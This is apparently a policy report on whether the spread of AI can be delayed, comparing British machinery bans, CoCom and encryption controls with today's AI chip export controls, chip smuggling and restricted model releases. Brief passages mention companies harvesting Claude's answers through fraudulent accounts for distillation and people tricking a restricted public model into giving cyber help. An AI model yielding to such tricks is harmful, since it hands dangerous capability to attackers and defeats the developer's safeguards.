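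Ordinary lawmaking would be too slow for a broad acceleration. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. If research ran 5.3 times faster, about 17 years of progress at the old pace would happen in that time. Governments would have to pass rules in advance and tie them to measurable warning signs, or give an agency the power to act quickly. Political resistance might slow the acceleration. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But if new algorithms produced most of the progress, cancelling data centres would slow it less.

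Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. The most useful would be an experiment inside an AI company that randomly gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compared the research they finished. This would show how much a more capable model adds, without relying on researchers' impressions. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, since outsiders have no good figures for spending on running models. Estimates of algorithmic progress also need better data, because companies have revealed little about the computing power behind models released since 2024.

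To measure AI's effect on the wider economy, the Census Bureau would need to keep its question the same for several years, and economists would need to link firms' use of AI on particular tasks to what those firms produce. If AI resembles electricity, the largest gains should appear in firms that have reorganised their work around it. If it instead changes the pace of growth, research should keep speeding up even when companies stop adding staff and chips. Nobody can observe that directly while companies are still adding both as fast as they can, so governments will probably have to rely on estimates. The companies could give regulators the underlying data in confidence if they fear that publishing it would help their rivals.

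## Past attempts to stop useful technologies from spreading

Governments have sometimes tried to stop a technology from spreading, either to gain time to adapt to it or to deny it to a rival. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would work for AI, and cite as a precedent the US government's attempt to restrict encryption, which it largely abandoned in 2000. Britain had earlier tried to keep its textile machinery from leaving the country, and during the Cold War the United States and its allies refused to sell advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. All three controls eventually ended, but that is little evidence that they failed, because a control may have caused a long delay by the time it ends.

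### Britain's artisans and machines

Britain first tried to keep its skilled workers. After France and Russia recruited British watchmakers and metalworkers, Parliament made such recruitment a crime in 1718. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit property in Britain. From 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machines, and it soon extended the ban to drawings and models of them. In the 1780s it added tools for the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

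Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced these efforts through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated them. He found that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became harder to enforce and more contradictory over time. Samuel Mearbeck, for example, reached Boston with his cutlery tools, and American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He wrote home in 1817 that he had made them laugh by quoting a satirical poem that blames such an oath on whoever demands it.

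Smugglers also took machines abroad. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Foreign governments also helped technology spread. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuarts, spent decades working for the French government, collecting samples and tools and persuading experienced English workers to move to France.

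Samuel Slater's career shows why the workers mattered. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire with Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, and in 1789 he sailed for New York disguised as a farm labourer and carrying no drawings. The merchant Moses Brown already had spinning machines in Rhode Island based on Arkwright's designs, but nobody there could make them work properly. By the end of 1790 Slater had built working machines and was spinning cotton by water power. The ban on emigration was therefore aimed at the right thing, but customs officers could not detect knowledge that a worker had memorised.

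The Cockerill family did even more for Belgium. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers in 1799. In 1817 his son John opened a works at Seraing that made steam engines and later locomotives. John reportedly boasted that new English inventions reached him within ten days. By then the export ban was protecting the Cockerills from British machine makers who wanted to sell to the same customers.

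The bans may have delayed the spread of Arkwright's machines by only a few years. A German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had a copy of Arkwright's 1771 Cromford mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784. Slater's machines started in the United States about 19 years after Arkwright's, but the bans did not cause all of that delay, since Americans were at war until 1783 and could buy British cloth cheaply afterwards. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy attributed the timing to markets and technical constraints as well as to efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

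In 1824 the British Parliament let artisans emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines, which made little sense because an emigrant could legally build abroad what he could not legally ship there. The Board of Trade then licensed some exports case by case, including machine tools that foreigners could use to make the textile machines they still couldn't buy from Britain. Machine makers wanted the ban lifted, while many mill owners wanted to keep the best machines from foreign competitors. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843, when free traders were winning similar arguments and the ban had become hard to defend even as a way to keep machines from foreigners.

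### Computers for the Soviet bloc

The Western embargo had far more resources. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They agreed on lists of goods that members should not sell to communist countries without approval, and the early lists included even typewriters. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government issued its own licences. Of the 17 members, only the United States also controlled what buyers did with the goods afterwards, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

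The allies often wanted to make these sales. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States kept Britain in the arrangement by letting it export its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling the faster ones.

Soviet agencies got around CoCom by using spies, buying from companies that lied on licence applications, and buying through countries outside CoCom, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet programme met more than 3,500 requests for specific equipment and documents, and by the Soviets' own estimate about 70% of what it acquired was under export control. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine Company and Norway's Kongsberg supplied milling machines and their electronic controls, which Soviet factories used to make quieter submarine propellers.

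Despite all this, Soviet computing stayed well behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered equivalent civilian products. By this measure, the Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. Most Soviet microprocessors followed American designs, with some changes to suit Soviet factories. The CIA thought the lag would be several years longer if it could also count quality and the number of machines produced. That may partly explain why a 1986 CIA report put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind.

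It is much harder to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the 1986 study described export controls as only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. The 1985 study listed many such faults: factories put quotas ahead of quality, managers had little reason to take risks, and secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. Officials also feared that computers would weaken their control of information.

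The Soviet Union once legally bought an entire factory, which comes close to a natural experiment because no embargo restricted the plant. A Japanese company built it in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that suited military systems, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but according to the CIA it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were poor. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, so even at full capacity the plant would have been producing an outdated technology.

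Soviet organisations also wasted the technology they managed to get. Merton mentions a 1975 survey which found that 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

This evidence makes it unlikely that CoCom was the main cause of the lag, but it doesn't show that CoCom had no effect. The CIA expected that Soviet industry could narrow particular gaps if it obtained complete factories or detailed production knowledge. It also noted that American chip makers improved by producing in huge volumes, which quickly revealed the steps that spoiled chips. A country that could smuggle in only a few production machines would have had less chance to learn this way. *Minding the Gap*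 (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, found that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy. The embargo and the faults of the Soviet system may therefore have reinforced each other, in which case nobody can say exactly how much of the lag each caused.

East Germany provides better evidence that access mattered. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the information that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989 with changes in the productivity gap between the two Germanies in each industry. They estimated that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. A few valuable pieces of information accounted for most of the gain. If stolen knowledge helped that much, withholding knowledge must have done East Germany some harm.

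Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite its poor enforcement. The West kept its lead while the embargo was in force, but it would be too generous to say that CoCom caused the Soviet lag. The embargo may also have done more harm to civilian industry than to the armed forces, which it was mainly meant to restrain. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that other users faced the shortages.

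The embargo also cost its members money. A National Academy of Sciences report estimated that export controls cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in 1985, though a Pentagon official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) rejected its conclusions and called the programme "very effective". By the end of the decade, Soviet buyers could legally get personal computers made in Taiwan or South Korea. CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990 and closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

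### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, the United States classed all encryption products as munitions. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. These rules were manageable for a firm selling cipher machines to a foreign ministry but made little sense for one selling software through shops.

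The policy also weakened encryption inside the United States, although Congress never restricted its use there. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, and foreign customers could tell they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore used weak encryption in all their products or left encryption out.

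In 1992 the government agreed to approve some encryption products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. An ordinary personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key by trial and error in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find. Even weak encryption could have hindered the intelligence agencies if everyone had used it, because their equipment had a fraction of a second to check whether a message was worth recording.

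In the 1970s, academics published the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him but eventually dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, won two court rulings that he had a free-speech right to publish his own encryption code online, though the case ended without a final decision.

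The government also tried to preserve its access to encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed a standard called Clipper, under which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, but few people adopted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the government eased its rules in 1996 for products with a similar "key recovery" feature, then backed away from that requirement two years later. In September 1998 it also relaxed its controls on 56-bit products, two months after campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

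By that time online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to supply it. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The government also wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, but American firms had little reason to make it while they couldn't export it. In January 2000 the government issued rules that let firms export most ordinary encryption products, whatever the key length.

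Diffie and Landau opposed the controls on encryption but judged that these had succeeded for forty of their fifty years. For much of that time the controls were easy to maintain, because hardly anyone except governments wanted encryption. Once ordinary businesses needed it, the controls lasted less than a decade. They still delayed its everyday use in those years, although anyone determined enough could get a strong encryption program.

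The export policy still left people vulnerable 15 years after the government dropped it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak keys that companies had added for export, and that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

### What a country needs besides access

Export controls do not seem to have been the main barrier to the spread of British textile machinery, because it spread slowly even after Parliament lifted the ban in 1843. In 1911, Britain and the United States still had 61% of the world's cotton spindles in factories. The poorer and less industrial countries had 22% between them, according to Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*.

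"Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution" argues that most people outside Western Europe and North America could not read about how industrial machines worked. Its search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that in 1870, 84% of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 technical books to choose from. Books in other languages were of little use to a manufacturer who could not read them, even though no government was hiding them.

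Japan was in much the same position in 1870. Its translators had no words for much of what they were translating, so the government sponsored dictionaries that created standard ones. A translator combined the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message" to make a word for "telegraph". At least 74% of the translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, and their share more than doubled over the next 13 years.

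Many other things changed in Japan during those years, so Juhász and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern. They compared the words in each industry's English-language manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. The closer the match, the more that industry should have gained from British inventions. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations did. Countries that used the four main technical languages showed a similar but weaker pattern, and other countries on average showed none.

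This is good evidence that Japan's growth had something to do with absorbing British technology, but weaker evidence that the books mattered most, because Japan invested in several ways of absorbing technology at once. By 1890 about nine in ten boys and seven in ten girls attended elementary school. The government also hired some 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. One official said a "dead machine" was not enough without a "live machine", meaning a person who could teach. Moses Brown had discovered the same thing in Rhode Island. Juhász and colleagues describe access to written knowledge as necessary but not sufficient.

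A control's effect depends partly on the target country's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to put the technology to use. A ban is almost unnecessary against a country with very little of this capacity, because it could not do much with the technology anyway. A more capable rival has more to lose. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped East Germany most in industries where its technology was already close to West Germany's. But such a rival is also the best placed to find a substitute or invent its own version. A ban probably causes the longest delay in countries between these extremes, which could use the technology but would struggle to develop it alone.

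### Which cases people remember

These three cases could make controls seem to fail more often than they do, because bans that fail publicly leave more records, such as repeal acts, parliamentary inquiries, court rulings and protest T-shirts printed with code. There is much less to write about when a ban works, especially if it stops a technology before many people have found a use for it. A technology stopped that early would not appear on any list of general-purpose technologies.

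Peaceful nuclear explosions are one largely forgotten example. Between 1965 and 1988 the Soviet Union set off more than 100 for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out fires in gas wells. The United States had a similar programme, and engineers had great hopes for the technology. Both countries stopped, and almost every state has since signed a treaty banning all such explosions, though it has not formally taken effect. Cost and fallout would probably have limited the technology anyway, but nobody can be sure how useful it would have become with another fifty years of practice.

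Other technologies spread slowly because they were difficult to reproduce as well as restricted. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example. Venice forbade its glassmakers to emigrate and dominated the European trade in fine mirrors for more than a century, until France lured some of them away in the 1660s. China copied Soviet fighters for decades, but many of its best fighters still depended on Russian engines in the 2010s.

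The bias can also run the other way, because officials may credit a control with a delay that had another cause, as they could easily have done with CoCom. A fair test would follow every technology that governments restricted at a given date, chosen before anyone knew the result. CoCom's old lists could provide such a sample. Researchers would still need to compare each item with similar goods that weren't listed, which would be difficult because CoCom chose items for their military importance.

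### Delay and its price

The three cases offer little support for the claim that technologies with many uses are impossible to contain. Spinning machines served one industry, and encryption has many users but does only one kind of job. Computers are the clearest general-purpose technology of the three, yet the target of the restrictions stayed furthest behind in computing, and for longest.

Breadth mattered indirectly. As more people found uses for computers and encryption, more companies lost sales because of the controls and lobbied against them. British machine makers had done the same. Foreign suppliers strengthened the companies' case, because blocking a sale might only hand it to a competitor. Controls on a technology with many uses therefore seem likely to become more expensive over time, even if officials can still enforce them.

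None of these cases gives a reliable estimate of the delay caused by controls alone. The British bans may have accounted for a few of the 13 to 19 years that Arkwright's system took to reach Germany and the United States. CoCom accounted for an unknown part of a Soviet lag of roughly three to ten years. Encryption controls held back everyday use of encryption for perhaps five years after the web created large demand for it. These rough guesses make it hard to argue either that controls cause no delay or that they stop a technology for good.

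How much a delay of a few years matters depends partly on how fast the technology improves. The CIA thought that Soviet computing had made real progress but that the West and Japan had outpaced it. In the 1980s the capacity of the best memory chips rose about fourfold every three years, so a country six years behind had chips with a sixteenth of the capacity. A six-year delay in getting Arkwright's machines would have put a country at much less of a disadvantage. A short delay could therefore matter a great deal for AI while models are improving quickly, provided the rival cannot copy the latest model.

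## Whether AI has a chokepoint that earlier technologies lacked

Governments have a chokepoint for frontier AI that they never had for steam or software. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. By contrast, any good nineteenth-century machine shop could build a steam engine once its mechanics knew how, and anybody with a computer can copy a program.

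But training produces a file that people can copy like any other, and other developers can usually train a similar model before long, so the chokepoint is useful only for delaying the spread of AI.

### From chip design to data centre

An advanced AI chip goes through six main steps before anyone can train a model on it:

1. **Design.** Nvidia designs most AI chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest.
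2. **Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on silicon.
3. **Fabrication.** TSMC uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan.
4. **Memory.** Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.
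5. **Packaging and assembly.** TSMC and its subcontractors join processor and memory in one package, and firms such as Super Micro and Dell build the packages into servers.
6. **Installation.** Cloud companies and AI developers connect thousands of servers in data centres.

The chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

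Chips also have physical properties that software lacks, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats them as a good point of control. Officials can count chips as they leave the few factories that make them. They can keep chips from a buyer, because a chip in one company's data centre is not in anyone else's. They can also, at least in principle, trace a chip through sales records and inspections.

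Another advantage is that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades. A country that loses its chip supplier therefore falls behind even if it keeps every chip it owns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) infers that selling a country the means to make chips is riskier than selling it chips, because a factory can keep producing them for many years. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limiting chipmaking equipment to countries likely to comply with future inspections.

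Large data centres are hard to hide. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement, in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Running the 2025 capacity took about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. A government could conceal a small cluster inside an ordinary factory, but satellites can usually pick out the cooling equipment and substations of a site that draws hundreds of megawatts.

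Kahn and Horowitz accept that the chip supply chain is concentrated, but they expect Chinese companies to reproduce much of it in time, especially since export controls make this more profitable. They are probably right in the long run. But in 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

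### Four years of American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, left the arithmetic almost unchanged, and sold China nearly 240,000 of the resulting A800 and H800 chips in a year, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

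BIS banned those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but could move data in and out of memory very quickly. This made it poor for training models but good for running them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before BIS required a licence to export it in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction that July, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

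Policy towards other countries also changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Beijing reportedly approved imports in March, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), but later withheld permission for large shipments. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong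 Kong.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued hardest for these sales, had left the company the week before.

Two days after Nvidia's statement, a new BIS rule on renting chips took effect. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips. The practice had seemed legal, although BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned it. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will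 provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s. Most exports to those four countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

The policy could easily change again. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His commerce secretary favours sales and his treasury secretary is more hawkish. That week Trump also suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, might go to China in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. The United States clearly has a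 chokepoint, but it has changed its policy on how to use it roughly once a year.

### Where the chips went

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment passes through a third country, and stop a banned company from renting equivalent computing. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

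Smugglers have taken advantage of this. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. The indictment says he helped set up dummy servers to show an American inspector after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In a smaller case, the owner of a California company allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

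Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total smuggled in two ways. The first started with publicly alleged cases, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounted these for false claims and failed deliveries, then scaled them up, assuming that investigators and reporters had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to sell. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The similarity of the two results is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely partly on the same journalism, and the actual detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

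Trade statistics also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

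Enforcement has become more serious. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. But the authorities mostly found these schemes after the chips were gone, so the prosecutions may deter future smugglers but recover few chips.

### How much computing each country has

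ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up China's computing from every source it could identify:

| Source of China's AI computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
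| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from what Chinese models would need for training and use.

Other published figures for China are lower, mostly because they leave something out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch's estimate for smuggling (about 3 percentage points) and ChinaTalk's for renting (about 5) brings the share to roughly 13%. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives about 10% for Chinese companies and 70% for American ones. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Google, Microsoft,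 Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

All these figures compare chips by their rated arithmetic speed, which overstates the performance of chips with weak software or memory. By this measure, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing in 2025, but nobody outside China knows how well its chips perform in large clusters.

The gap is due partly to American controls and partly to China's own decisions, just as Soviet decisions contributed to the Soviet gap in computing under CoCom. Beijing has kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more rated computing power than all the foreign AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally.

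The November rule could still make a considerable difference, because more than a third of China's estimated computing is rented. A data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a customer in an afternoon, whereas smuggled chips are practically impossible to recover. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

### Once somebody has trained the model

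Chip controls limit how many large models a country can train and how widely it can use them. They are much worse at keeping a particular capability scarce once someone has achieved it. In October 2025 Epoch used its Capabilities Index to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That December the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, put the gap at four to eight months.

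Such estimates may understate the gap on difficult work. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and an average can hide a longer lag in one field, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap still seems to be on the order of months.

Followers also benefit from better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. Other estimates run from sixfold to sixteenfold. If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of *r* each year, a $1 billion run will cost $10 million after ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years:

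| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $100 million | Years until $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |

These times are much longer than the open-weight lag. In six months the cost would fall only by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate and 4 at the fastest. A developer that matches a billion-dollar model within six months must therefore be spending hundreds of millions of dollars or learning directly from the leader, and probably both.

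Followers can learn from a leader in several ways. Just knowing that something is possible saves them from expensive dead ends. They also learn from researchers who change jobs or publish papers. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation.

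Small developers will probably take longer than the table implies. The price of the final training run leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly at very large scale, so a developer with $10 million gains less from them than the average suggests. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods.

A criminal group or small country does not have to train its own model if a well-funded company publishes one. A few open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, therefore largely determine how long a dangerous capability stays scarce. Chip controls could lengthen that period by slowing these developers down. They could also shorten it if the developers responded to a chip shortage by giving their models away so that users would supply the hardware.

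This makes the chokepoint more useful against a rival state than against a small group of criminals. A state that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs millions of chips, but someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few rented servers. Kahn and Horowitz add that even states will have less reason to accumulate restricted chips if slightly older open models can do most of what they want.

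### Two restricted releases

AI companies can also decide who uses a model, and two releases in 2026 tested how well that works.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool.

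Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was very short. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public. This fits Patel's expectation that several companies will be able to supply each new capability.

It did not necessarily end the defenders' advantage, because OpenAI could still refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. An open-weight equivalent would end it. If the estimated lags of three to eight months hold, one should have appeared between early July and early December 2026. Part of the capability may have been available all along. The security company AISLE reported in April that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when shown the relevant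 code. But finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the task, so the test does not show that those models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

OpenAI tried a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September. Ordinary customers could use a version that refused advanced cyber requests, while only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions, Axios reported at the time. This keeps fewer people from the model's harmless uses, but it fails against anyone who can trick the public version into helping. By late November Astra had been out for eleven weeks, less than even the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag, so the absence of an open equivalent would not yet be much evidence of how well the restriction was working.

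### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience partly because they expect restrictions to gain only a few months. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help.

People who value a short lead can point to software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. A lead of three to eight months is therefore long enough for a competent company to fix many flaws, particularly with the strongest model to help.

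The WannaCry attack of 2017 gives some support to both sides. In March, two months before the attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used, and computers with the patch were safe. But the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the patch. Two months was enough time for well-run organisations, but not for hospitals with old machines and few technicians. A head start for software makers will do less good unless someone also helps their customers install the fixes.

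So a few months probably has real value against cyberattacks, if defenders get access and use it, but much less against a biological threat. In the rivalry between states, its value depends on what the leader does with the time, as Kahn and Horowitz say. The United States has a larger advantage in that rivalry in its number of chips, and that advantage could last for years.

Better evidence could narrow this dispute. The UK AI Security Institute or a similar body could run each new open-weight model on the same private cyber and biology tests it used on earlier closed models, and publish how long the open models took to match the closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI could report how many of the flaws found under restricted access had patches, and how many users had installed them, by the time a comparable open model appeared. If most users had installed the patches by then, the delay was useful.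 If the flaws were still open in most hospitals and power companies, the evidence would favour Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

The value of chip controls is harder to test. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to report how much computing their Chinese customers rent, which would at least replace guesses with numbers. The November rule might then serve as an experiment, since Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027 if a chip shortage is limiting them. But Nvidia stopped shipments in the same week, and Beijing was already holding back imports, so it will be difficult to tell which of the three caused any delay.

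## Whether use can be governed when spread cannot

If chip controls and restricted releases can only delay the spread of AI, governments will eventually have to deal with people who already have it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and Patel compares it to industrialisation, but all three rely on rules about use. Steam boilers, factories and electric wiring are good precedents, because governments and insurers made them much less dangerous without keeping them from anyone. But this usually took decades, and they had some advantages that AI regulators may lack.

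### Boilers on the rivers

One historian estimated that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people.

The law was weak. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the U.S. Congress barred anyone with an interest in making engines from the job. But the law gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Many glanced at the boiler, and even a careful look was nearly useless without a pressure test.

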